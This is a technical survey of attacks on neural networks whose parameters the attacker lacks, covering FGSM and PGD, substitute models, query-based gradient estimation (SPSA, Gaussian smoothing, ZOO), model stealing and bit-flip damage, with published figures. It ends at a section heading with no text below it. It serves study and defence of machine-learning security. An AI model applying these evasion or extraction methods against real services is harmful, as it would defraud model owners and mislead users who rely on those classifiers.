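# Attacks on neural networks without full knowledge of their parameters: gradient estimation and weight recovery

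## What an attacker knows about a model, and why the parameters matter

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, which are together called its parameters. Training sets the parameters, and they normally stay fixed afterwards, while users send in images, text or other inputs and read the answers. People attack networks to make them answer wrongly, to copy them without the owner's consent, or to break them. The early attacks on deep networks assumed that the attacker knew every parameter, because they used a derivative of the network's error that an attacker can't compute exactly without the parameters. Researchers have since found attacks that don't need this assumption. An attacker can estimate the derivative from the network's answers, recover the parameters, or use only some of them.

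### Weights, biases and activation functions

A network works in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and usually puts every resulting number through a fixed activation function. With two layers the formula is

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The input $x$ could be, for example, the 784 pixel values of a small image of a handwritten digit. Each row of $W_1$, with its entry in $b_1$, belongs to one hidden neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels. The activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit) is $\max(0, z)$, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" when it is negative. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, the whole network is a linear function of its input. Its slope changes only at inputs where a neuron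 switches.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, write deeper networks as nested functions, $f_n(\theta_n, \dots f_2(\theta_2, f_1(\theta_1, x)))$, where $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of layer $i$ and $\theta$ for the parameters of all layers.

A classifier outputs one number $f_j$, called a logit, for each class $j$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive scores that add up to one: $p_j = e^{f_j} / \sum_k e^{f_k}$. For instance, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become scores of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the name of the class with the highest score.

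### Two gradients

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $y$ is the correct class. A common choice is $-\log p_y$, which is near zero when the correct class gets a score near one and grows as that score falls.

The loss has a gradient with respect to the parameters, $\nabla_\theta L$, and this is the one that training uses. It lists how much the loss would change if each weight or bias moved slightly, and training moves them all downhill. An attacker who wants to fool a finished network holds the parameters still and takes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which lists how much the loss would change if each pixel moved slightly. For the two-layer network it is

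$$\nabla_x L = W_1^\top D\, W_2^\top (p - e_y)$$

where $e_y$ has a one at the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each neuron that is on and a zero for each that is off. The formula reads from right to left. It starts with the error in the scores, carries it back through $W_2$, drops whatever arrives at neurons that are off, and carries the rest back through $W_1$ to the pixels. This is backpropagation. The same backward pass also gives the parameter gradient: for $W_1$ it is $D\,W_2^\top(p - e_y)\,x^\top$.

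The calculation needs every parameter. The weights appear directly in the formula, while the biases affect it indirectly, since $b_1$ helps determine which neurons are on and both biases affect $p$. An attacker needs $W_2$ to begin the backward pass and $W_1$ to finish it.

### Attacks with every parameter in hand

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model answer wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network assign the image $x + r$ to a class of their choosing. Because an exact search is hard, they used a standard gradient-based optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for the chosen class. For every image they tried, on three kinds of network, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell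 from the original. Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Digits under random noise with a standard deviation of 1 still got the right label about half the time, although people could hardly read them.

The optimiser was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

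$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The argument for why this should work starts with a single linear neuron. If it has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. With 784 inputs, weights all of size 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the sum shifts by 19.6. If the signs are drawn at random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.7. Knowing the signs of the weights therefore makes the shift 28 times larger in this example, and the factor grows with the number of inputs.

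On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a step of $\varepsilon = 0.25$ made a one-layer classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test images and a deeper network misclassify 89.4%. That step is large for a photograph, but MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also showed an example with $\varepsilon = 0.007$ on GoogLeNet, a network for photographs.

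They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, noting that designers choose functions like ReLU to keep networks close to linear and easy to train. This explanation has not held up as well as the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a direct test that located the points where a network bends along the line from an image to its FGSM counterpart. The image and its counterpart lay in different linear regions, and the network bent more often in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

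If the network bends along the way, the gradient at the starting point goes out of date, and it makes sense to take several smaller steps and recompute it each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual yardstick:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

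The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ brings the result back within the permitted limit. If no pixel may differ from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, $\Pi$ clips each pixel to that range. Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attacker who uses only gradients will do much better than PGD.

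### Secrecy as protection, and the substitute model

These attacks all need the parameters $\theta$, which a company can withhold by keeping the weights on its own server and returning only answers. Papernot and colleagues wrote in 2016 that evaluating the gradients requires the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) and the parameters, so an outsider cannot mount such an attack directly. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) still called this dependence a significant shortcoming of many attacks, although by then several groups had learned to estimate the gradient from a model's answers.

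Mądry and colleagues found that withholding a network's parameters weakened attacks but did not stop them. They hardened networks by training them on adversarial examples and then attacked them. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks with full access and 64% against attacks made without its gradients. On MNIST, the figures were 89% and over 95%.

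Szegedy and colleagues found early on that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. In one of their tests, digits altered to defeat a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons also caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with two hidden layers of 100, while stronger random noise caused no errors. The rate was only 6.6% in the opposite direction, so the examples transferred, but unreliably.

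Papernot and colleagues turned it into a method. Their attacker trains a substitute model to stand in for the target, computes exact gradients on the substitute, whose parameters are no secret, and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the target. The attacker needs no large training set of their own:

1. Collect a very small set of typical inputs, for example ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them and train the substitute on the answers.
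3. Shift each input by a small amount in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, add these new inputs to the set, and return to the labelling.

The third step is meant to save queries by requesting labels for inputs where the target's decision is likely to vary. Substitutes trained on random noise did not learn. A network hosted by MetaMind, an online service, misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with a substitute. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, although the substitutes for those were plain logistic regressions. In each case the researchers attacked a model through their own account and saw only its labels. The attack also evaded defences designed to make adversarial examples harder to construct, because a defence applied to the target does not change the substitute.

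### Degrees of access

Between holding everything and reading labels there are several intermediate positions.

| Access | What the attacker has | What this means for the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | Every weight and bias | Exact, by backpropagation |
| Some parameters | Some layers, some stored bits, or a public model from which the owner made the target | Incomplete or approximate |
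| Logits | The raw outputs for any chosen input | Estimates only |
| Scores | The probabilities | Estimates only; adding a constant to every logit leaves the scores as they were |
| Label | The name of the winning class | Most small changes to the input produce no visible change at all |

An attacker in any of the last three rows can only send inputs and read the answers. Each exchange is one query. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) proposes comparing these attacks by how much information each answer contains and how many queries they take. A low query count doesn't make an attack practical if it needs full-precision logits that no real service returns.

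The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems and released a new draft in November 2026. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows. It also considers the attacker's goals, objectives and capabilities, the type of learning method, and the stage of the model's life at which the attack takes place. In its announcement, NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on agentic systems, meaning models that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, and invited comments until 18 December.

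*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about the system, though they may be able to query it. Gray-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

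Taken literally, this makes an attacker who has every weight but has never seen the training data a gray-box attacker. Papers about gradients generally call this attacker white-box, because backpropagation requires the architecture and parameters but not the training set. This narrower sense is more useful for questions about gradients. "Partial knowledge" then means having some of the model's parameters, or parameters closely related to them.

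### Fooling, copying and damaging

What an attacker needs to know depends on the aim. An attacker who wants to fool the model changes the input rather than the model, so the relevant quantity is the input gradient. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion and classify it as a violation of the system's integrity.

Some attackers want a copy of the model itself so that they can use it without paying. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model stealing, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) attribute this motive to the cost of the data, expertise and computing needed for training, which providers recoup by charging per query. They found that most published attacks train a substitute, also called a surrogate, clone or knockoff, which imitates the target's behaviour but may have unrelated parameters. Recovering the parameters themselves is more ambitious. If it succeeds, the copy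 is functionally equivalent to the target, meaning that it gives the same answers on all or nearly all inputs, and the attacker is back in the white-box position. The 2025 NIST edition classifies both kinds of copying under privacy, which it defines broadly enough to include the confidentiality of a model's weights.

An attacker damages a model by altering its stored parameters, for instance through bit flips, which are hardware faults that turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The parameter gradient indicates which weights would do the most harm if changed. This aim fits the 2025 taxonomy less well, because the closest category, model control, covers attackers who plant a hidden trigger in a model or send malicious updates while several parties train one together, but not attackers who cause memory faults in a finished model.

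### Reordering and rescaling neurons

There is a limit to how exactly anyone can recover parameters from answers, however many queries they make. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 4)$$

Writing the second neuron first swaps the two rows of $W_1$, and with them the two entries of $b_1$ and the two outgoing weights in $W_2$, but it does not change the function. Nor does it matter if somebody multiplies the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by ten and divides its outgoing weight by ten, which gives

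$$f(x) = 0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x + 10) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 4)$$

Both versions output 37 at $x = 6$, and they agree at every other input too, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. Rounding errors aside, an attacker cannot use queries to find out whether the owner's file contains a 2 or a 20. A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ possible orderings, and each neuron can be rescaled independently. Recovering the parameters by queries therefore always means recovering them up to reordering and positive rescaling.

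The factor has to be positive. Multiplying the first neuron's weight and bias by $-1$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x - 1)$, which is active exactly where the original was inactive, and in general changing the outgoing weight alone cannot compensate for that. Both versions switch at the same point, $x = -1/2$, so an attacker who has found that point knows the neuron's weight and bias up to a factor and still has to determine the factor's sign.

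An attacker can fool the model using any of the equivalent copies, because networks that compute the same function have the same input gradient. The ambiguity matters more to someone who wants to corrupt a particular stored weight, because the effect of a bit flip depends on the numbers in memory and their locations, and an attacker cannot learn either from queries alone.

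## Estimating a gradient from function values

An attacker without the parameters can estimate the input gradient by comparing the model's outputs at nearby inputs. If the model returns scores, each query gives one value of the loss, since $-\log p_y$ depends only on the score of class $y$. Statisticians and engineers worked out how to estimate gradients from function values decades before anyone attacked a neural network, because they wanted to tune processes they could measure but not write down as formulas.

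### One coordinate at a time

Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1952), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function*, considered a statistician who wants to find the setting $x$ at which some process gives the best average result. The statistician doesn't know the curve but can take a noisy measurement at any setting. Kiefer and Wolfowitz gave a scheme that starts anywhere and converges in probability to the maximum. *An Adaptive Multidimensional Version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm* writes their rule as

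$$X_{n+1} = X_n + a_n\,\frac{\tilde f(X_n + c_n) - \tilde f(X_n - c_n)}{c_n}$$

where $\tilde f$ is a noisy measurement, $c_n$ is the distance to each measuring point, and $a_n$ controls how far the setting moves. The statistician measures on both sides of the current setting and moves towards the side with the higher result.

With $2c$ in the denominator the fraction becomes the central difference, an estimate of the slope. For a function of $d$ variables it gives one entry of the gradient at a time:

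$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + c\,e_i) - f(x - c\,e_i)}{2c}$$

Here $e_i$ has a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Measuring on both sides helps because the second-derivative terms in the expansions of the two values around $x$ are equal and cancel, which leaves an error of about $c^2 f'''/6$. A one-sided difference, $(f(x+c) - f(x))/c$, has an error of about $c f''/2$. For $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 1$, where the true slope is 3, the central difference with $c = 0.1$ gives 3.01 and the one-sided difference gives 3.31.

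Estimating a full gradient by central differences takes $2d$ function values, or $d + 1$ if one-sided differences are enough. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has $d = 268{,}203$ numbers, so one central-difference gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack like PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

### Changing all coordinates together

James Spall avoided the dependence on $d$ in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992). His method, SPSA, draws a random vector $\Delta$ whose entries are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, moves all the variables at once, and estimates every entry of the gradient from the same two values:

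$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + c\Delta) - f(x - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}$$

For small $c$, the numerator divided by $2c$ is close to $\sum_j g_j \Delta_j$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Dividing by $\Delta_i$ leaves $g_i$ plus every other $g_j$, each with a random sign. A single estimate can therefore be badly wrong, but the unwanted terms average to zero. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) gives the remaining bias as proportional to $c^2$, as for central differences.

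Spall's main claim was that, under fairly general conditions, SPSA reaches the same accuracy as finite differences in the same number of steps. In his example, a neural network with 412 weights controlled a simulated wastewater plant. Each step took two evaluations with SPSA and 824 with central differences. After 80 steps the two methods had reached similar losses, but SPSA had used 160 evaluations and central differences had used 65,920.

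### Gaussian smoothing

A programmer who has a function's code does not need to estimate its gradient from function values. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, recalled that since the early 1980s programs have been able to compute an entire gradient automatically with at most four times the computation needed for one function value, regardless of the number of variables. Gradient-free methods almost went out of use as a result. One of his reasons for their return was old software that outputs only function values and is too expensive to modify. An attacker who queries a model on someone else's server is in a similar position to a user of such software.

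Nesterov, whose paper later appeared in a journal with Vladimir Spokoiny as co-author (2017), replaced $f$ by an average over its surroundings:

$$f_s(x) = E[f(x + su)]$$

The $d$ entries of the vector $u$ are independent standard Gaussians, and $s$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. This smoothed function has a gradient even where $f$ has a kink. For example, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while its smoothed version has slope 1/2 there.

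To find the gradient of $f_s$, write the average as an integral and substitute $y = x + su$:

$$f_s(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2} s^d}\int f(y)\, e^{-\|y - x\|^2 / 2s^2}\, dy$$

The variable $x$ now appears only in the exponential. Differentiating that multiplies it by $(y - x)/s^2$, which is $u/s$, so

$$\nabla f_s(x) = \frac{1}{s}\,E[f(x + su)\,u]$$

The right-hand side contains values of $f$ but no derivatives, so anyone who can evaluate $f$ can approximate this side by drawing random directions and averaging. "Monte Carlo" refers here to this procedure.

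In this form the estimate is very noisy. If $f$ is about 5 near $x$ and $s = 0.01$, every sample contains roughly $500u$, which says nothing about the slope and cancels only over a great many samples. Since $u$ averages to zero, one can subtract $f(x)$, or use each direction together with its opposite, without changing the expected value:

$$\nabla f_s(x) = E\left[\frac{f(x+su) - f(x)}{s}\,u\right] = E\left[\frac{f(x+su) - f(x-su)}{2s}\,u\right]$$

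Averaging the last expression over $n$ random directions gives the paired Monte Carlo gradient estimate, which takes $2n$ queries. It closely resembles SPSA, except that SPSA divides by $u_i$ instead of multiplying by it. Multiplying and dividing give the same result when the entries are $\pm1$. Gaussian entries can be very close to zero, so Spall's conditions exclude them from his formula, but multiplying by them does no harm.

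Evolution strategies lead to the same expression. These methods keep a probability distribution over candidate solutions, draw a batch from it, score each candidate, and shift the distribution towards the better ones. Natural evolution strategies (NES) shift it along the gradient of the expected score. If the distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width $s$ around $x$, the expected score is $f_s(x)$. "Natural" refers to a correction for how far apart two distributions are, which in this case changes only the length of the gradient. In papers on attacks, NES usually means the paired Gaussian estimate, as in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019).

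### An example by hand

Take $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$, whose gradient is $(3, -4)$ everywhere, and estimate it at the origin with $s = 0.1$.

For the direction $u = (1, 1)$, the two values are $f(0.1, 0.1) = -0.1$ and $f(-0.1, -0.1) = 0.1$. Their difference divided by 0.2 is $-1$, and multiplying by $u$ gives the estimate $(-1, -1)$, whose first entry has the wrong sign.

For $u = (1, -1)$ the values are 0.7 and $-0.7$, the slope is 7, and the estimate is $(7, -7)$. The average of the two estimates is $(3, -4)$, the exact gradient.

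The result is exact because the function is linear and the two directions are at right angles. Drawing $(1, 1)$ twice would have given $(-1, -1)$ again. Even that poor estimate points uphill, because a small step along it changes the function in proportion to $3 \times (-1) + (-4) \times (-1) = 1$, which is positive. In general, for small $s$ each sample is $(g \cdot u)\,u$, and its inner product with $g$ is $(g \cdot u)^2$, which can't be negative.

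### Choosing the step size

Both the one-sided and the paired estimate average to the gradient of the smoothed function, not of $f$ itself. For $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 1$, the true slope is 3 and the smoothed slope is $3 + 3s^2$, or 3.03 with $s = 0.1$. Nesterov proved that the bias, the difference between the two gradients, is at most $s^2 L_2 (d+4)^2/6$ for functions whose second derivatives change at a rate of at most $L_2$. This is a worst-case bound, and its factor $(d+4)^2$ is large for images.

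Pairing reduces the scatter without changing the bias, because the curvature terms cancel within each pair. In Nesterov's bounds on the size of a single sample, the curvature term is a quarter as large with pairing as without it.

Hayes (2018), in *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, measured how much this matters when an attacker uses the estimates. He attacked 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels. With pairing, every attack succeeded at all three step sizes he tried, and it hardly mattered whether the random directions were Gaussian, uniform or made of plus and minus ones. Without pairing the step size was critical:

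| SPSA estimate | Step size | Successful attacks | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 0.01 | 100% | 14,586 |
| Paired | 0.0001 | 100% | 19,916 |
| One-sided | 0.01 | 9.88% | 50,206 |
| One-sided | 0.001 | 91.59% | 23,816 |
| One-sided | 0.0001 | 99.89% | 10,244 |

At the smallest step, the one-sided version needed about half as many queries, as expected, since all its samples share the value $f(x)$. The failures at 0.01 are unsurprising, because changing each of the image's 268,203 numbers by 0.01 moves the image a distance of about 5, far enough for the effect of curvature to outweigh that of the slope.

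A smaller $s$ reduces the approximation error, but rounding and noise in the answers limit how small $s$ can usefully be. Suppose each answer may be off by up to $\eta$. In one dimension, this adds an error of up to $\eta/s$ to the central difference, on top of an approximation error of about $M s^2/6$ if the third derivative has size $M$. The sum is smallest at $s = (3\eta/M)^{1/3}$. With $M = 1$ and answers near 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the best $s$ is about 0.006 and the error is about 0.00002. If a service rounds its scores to three decimals, the best $s$ is about 0.11 and the error is 400 times larger. A much smaller $s$ would often return two identical scores, giving an estimated slope of zero. Sending the same input again helps against random noise but not against rounding.

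### How wrong an estimate can be and still work

Even with a perfect choice of $s$, the estimate is inaccurate because it uses too few directions. Each sample $(g \cdot u)\,u$ has mean $g$, but for Gaussian directions its mean squared length is $(d + 2)\|g\|^2$. Averaging $n$ samples divides the variance by $n$. With $n = 50$ and $d = 268{,}203$, the estimate is typically about 73 times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of that length is noise. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $1/73$, or 0.014.

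In general, the cosine is about $\sqrt{n/d}$ when $n$ is much smaller than $d$. This is because fifty measured slopes carry information about only fifty of the 268,203 dimensions, and a vector's squared length is on average spread evenly over randomly chosen dimensions. The measured dimensions therefore contain about $n/d$ of the gradient's squared length. A theorem by Cheng and colleagues leads to nearly the same figure, a squared cosine of $n/(d + n - 1)$ for random directions of unit length.

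The gradient's length takes far fewer queries to estimate than its direction. Cheng and colleagues estimate the squared length by averaging the squared slopes along random unit directions and multiplying by $d$. With 50 directions, the resulting length is accurate to within about 10%.

A cosine of 0.014 corresponds to an angle of 89.2 degrees, so each step is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Repeated steps still climb because their uphill components add up, while their sideways components point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. If the gradient stayed constant, 100 steps with 50 new directions each would be as good as one estimate from 5,000 directions, and the overall path would have a cosine of about 0.14 with the gradient. In practice, the gradient changes direction slowly from step to step. In attacks on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues found a typical cosine of 0.9 between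 the true gradients at successive steps.

An attacker also only needs to push the input into another class, not reach the highest possible loss. Ilyas and colleagues tested how much of the gradient a single FGSM step requires. They gave a randomly chosen 20% of the pixel values the correct sign and the rest random signs, and the step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so 60% of all signs were correct. If the gradient's entries roughly follow a bell curve, an estimate from 50 directions gets only about 50.4% of the signs right, and reaching 60% would take about 28,000 directions. A rough estimate is therefore enough for an attack of many steps, but usually not for a single-step attack.

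### Getting more from each query

Least squares uses the same slopes but estimates the gradient as the shortest vector that agrees with all of them. Ilyas and colleagues proved that this is almost no better than NES when there are far fewer queries than dimensions. They also showed that least squares is optimal if nothing is known about the gradient beforehand, so any real improvement must come from prior knowledge.

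Cheng and colleagues use a guess $v$ at the gradient's direction, such as the gradient of a substitute model. They tilt every random direction towards it:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1 - \lambda}\;w_i$$

where $w_i$ is a random unit vector at right angles to $v$. The best $\lambda$ depends on the cosine $\alpha$ between $v$ and the true gradient. An attacker can estimate $\alpha$ from the slope along $v$ and the gradient's length. Once $\alpha^2$ exceeds $(2n-1)/(d+2n-2)$, the best choice is $\lambda = 1$, which means using the guess alone. For 50 directions on the 299 by 299 image the threshold is a cosine of only 0.019, so even a very poor substitute can be worth more than 50 random directions.

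Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020), in *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, exploit the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. They fit a statistical model of these correlations with very few parameters. The simplest version has two, one shared by all pixels and one shared by all pairs of neighbours. They then treat each loss value as a noisy linear measurement of the gradient and compute the most plausible gradient given all the measurements. A slope measured in one place therefore improves the estimate for the pixels around it. The correlation matrix for a standard photograph has 150,528 rows, too many to handle directly, but its regular structure makes the computation feasible with a fast Fourier transform.

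### What theory says about dimension

Nesterov showed that for smooth convex functions, random search needs at most about $d$ times as many steps as gradient descent. In his test on a standard hard example, gradient descent took 7,654 steps to reach the highest accuracy he reported for the simple method, while random search took about $31{,}055d$ steps, roughly $4d$ times as many. He attributed the factor of four to a cautious step size. Using finite differences instead of exact slopes made practically no difference.

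Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) asked in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* whether a better method could avoid the factor $d$. They studied convex problems in which every measurement depends on a random sample of data. Up to constants, the number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is as follows:

| Information at each step | Steps needed | Relative to the gradient, for $d = 268{,}203$ |
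|---|---|---|
| The gradient | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 |
| Two function values | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 268,203 |
| Slopes along $m$ directions | $(1 + d/m)/\varepsilon^2$ | 5,365 for $m = 50$ |
| One function value | at least $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | at least $7 \times 10^{10}$ |

Duchi and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for two function values, so no method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The third row implies that the total number of function values hardly depends on $m$ as long as $m$ is well below $d$, so many steps with rough gradient estimates need about as many values as fewer steps with more accurate ones.

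Estimating a gradient from two function values is better than using one only if both values come from the same random sample, so that the noise they share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A model that adds fresh noise to every answer does not meet this condition. The advantage also disappears for linear functions.

For functions with kinks, such as ReLU networks, a single random direction can give very large estimates near a kink. Duchi and colleagues first move to a random point nearby and then take a much smaller difference there, so a kink is unlikely to lie between the two points they evaluate. In their bounds, this multiplies the number of steps by at most about $\log d$.

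Measurement noise mainly explains why these results seem to contradict Spall's claim that random directions save a factor of $d$ over finite differences. Near the optimum with noisy measurements, finite differences take $2d$ values, but each entry of the resulting gradient is about as noisy as one from a single SPSA pair, so the extra measurements help little. With exact answers, finite differences give nearly the exact gradient from $2d$ values, while random search uses about as many values on $d$ weaker steps. Random directions then have no advantage in the worst case, but they let an attacker take a first step after two queries and stop as soon as the model's answer changes.

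It is unclear how far the bounds apply to attacks, because they concern the distance to the minimum of the worst convex function, whereas a network's loss is not convex and an attacker can stop before reaching a minimum. For smooth non-convex functions, Nesterov proved only that random search reaches a point where the gradient is small, and the number of steps again grows in proportion to $d$.

### Curvature and reused queries

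A gradient gives the slope at a point, and the Hessian, the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives, describes how that slope changes nearby. Newton's method uses the Hessian to take shorter steps where the function bends sharply and longer ones where it is nearly straight. Estimating the Hessian by finite differences takes on the order of $d^2$ function values.

*Adaptive Stochastic Approximation by the Simultaneous Perturbation Method* (Spall, 2000) needs only four function values per step to estimate both the gradient and the Hessian. Two values at $x \pm c\Delta$ give the usual SPSA gradient. The method also evaluates the function a small random step away from each of these two points, which gives a rough gradient at each. The difference between these rough gradients shows how the slope changes along $\Delta$. A single Hessian estimate is very crude, so the method averages the estimates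 from all steps so far.

Gaussian smoothing offers another route. Differentiating $f_s$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2 f_s(x) = \frac{1}{s^2}\,E\big[f(x + su)\,(uu^\top - I)\big]$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For $f(x) = x^2$ in one dimension the right-hand side is $E[u^4] - E[u^2] = 3 - 1 = 2$, the correct second derivative. The division by $s^2$ makes this estimate more sensitive to noise than the gradient. Halving $s$ multiplies the variance due to noisy answers by 16, compared with 4 for the gradient.

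Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, reduce the variance in two ways. First, they subtract the batch average, rather than $f(x)$, from each value. They prove that this is the best constant to subtract in high dimensions, and it saves the query at $x$. Second, they reuse the values from the last few steps. Storing each value takes almost no memory, since a random seed is enough to recreate its direction. The old values were measured around earlier points, so reuse works only while the steps are short.

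On three test functions with 5,000 variables, the batch average alone made their Hessian estimates between 3.4 and 8 times as accurate as a randomised central difference. With reuse added, the error for one layer of a small image network fell by a factor of nine. Their optimiser, which applies the estimated curvature to every step, was on average 22 times as fast as Nesterov and Spokoiny's random search on four test functions. It also needed fewer iterations to fool a small digit classifier.

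The method never builds the full matrix, which would have 72 billion entries for the 299 by 299 image. A batch of $K$ directions gives curvature along only those directions, and the method assumes a fixed value $\lambda$ for all the others. With $K$ far below $d$, most of the curvature used in each step is this assumed value.

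## Gradient-estimation attacks on models that return scores, 2017 to 2026

Until 2017, attackers who couldn't see a network's weights mostly relied on transfer, which meant making adversarial examples on a substitute model and hoping the target model would misclassify them too. Transfer works best in an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, and an example that fools both models may still make them choose different wrong classes. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) reported in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that only 18% of the targeted examples had transferred in an earlier attack on Clarifai, an image-recognition company.

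Transfer also depends on how similar the two networks are. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, made adversarial examples on one CIFAR-10 network and tried them on two others. Up to 99% of the untargeted examples and 80% of the targeted ones worked against a smaller network of the same general design. Against a simpler network of a different design, at most 38% and 6% worked. If an example fails, the attacker has no obvious way to repair it, because the substitute's gradient doesn't show where the target differs.

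### ZOO: one pixel value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, dropped the substitute and estimated the target's own gradient by central differences. Their attack looks for a small change to the image $x_0$ by minimising

$$\|x - x_0\|^2 + c\,\max\big(\log p_y - \max_{i \neq y} \log p_i,\; 0\big)$$

where $p_y$ is the score of the correct class. The second term reaches zero when another class catches up, and from then on the attack only tries to make the change smaller. The logarithms matter because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly the whole score, and the raw scores of the others then barely move.

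A full gradient would take two queries per pixel value. Chen and colleagues instead picked 128 pixel values at random, measured their slopes with 256 queries, adjusted those 128 values and picked again. On small images the attack nearly matched one with full access to the weights:

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
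| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Best attack through a substitute | 40.6% | 26.7% | 76.1% | 11.5% |

The substitutes had the same architecture as their targets, which should have helped, but their training started from only 150 images. ZOO's success required many queries. One run on a 784-pixel digit could take 3,000 steps, or 768,000 queries, and the attack used up to nine runs to find a good value of $c$.

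Chen and colleagues ran their larger test on Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs of 299 by 299 pixels into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They searched for a change of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the photograph, which reduced the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072. Within 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries, the attack fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 images. The changes were about three times as large as those of the full-access attack, measured by Euclidean distance.

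They tried one targeted attack on Inception-v3, choosing the hard case of making the network label a bagel as a grand piano. The search began on a 32 by 32 pixel grid, later moved to finer grids, and then favoured regions where earlier changes had been largest. It first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual refinement, it did not succeed within 20,000 steps.

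### Whole gradients, grouped pixels and the test on Clarifai

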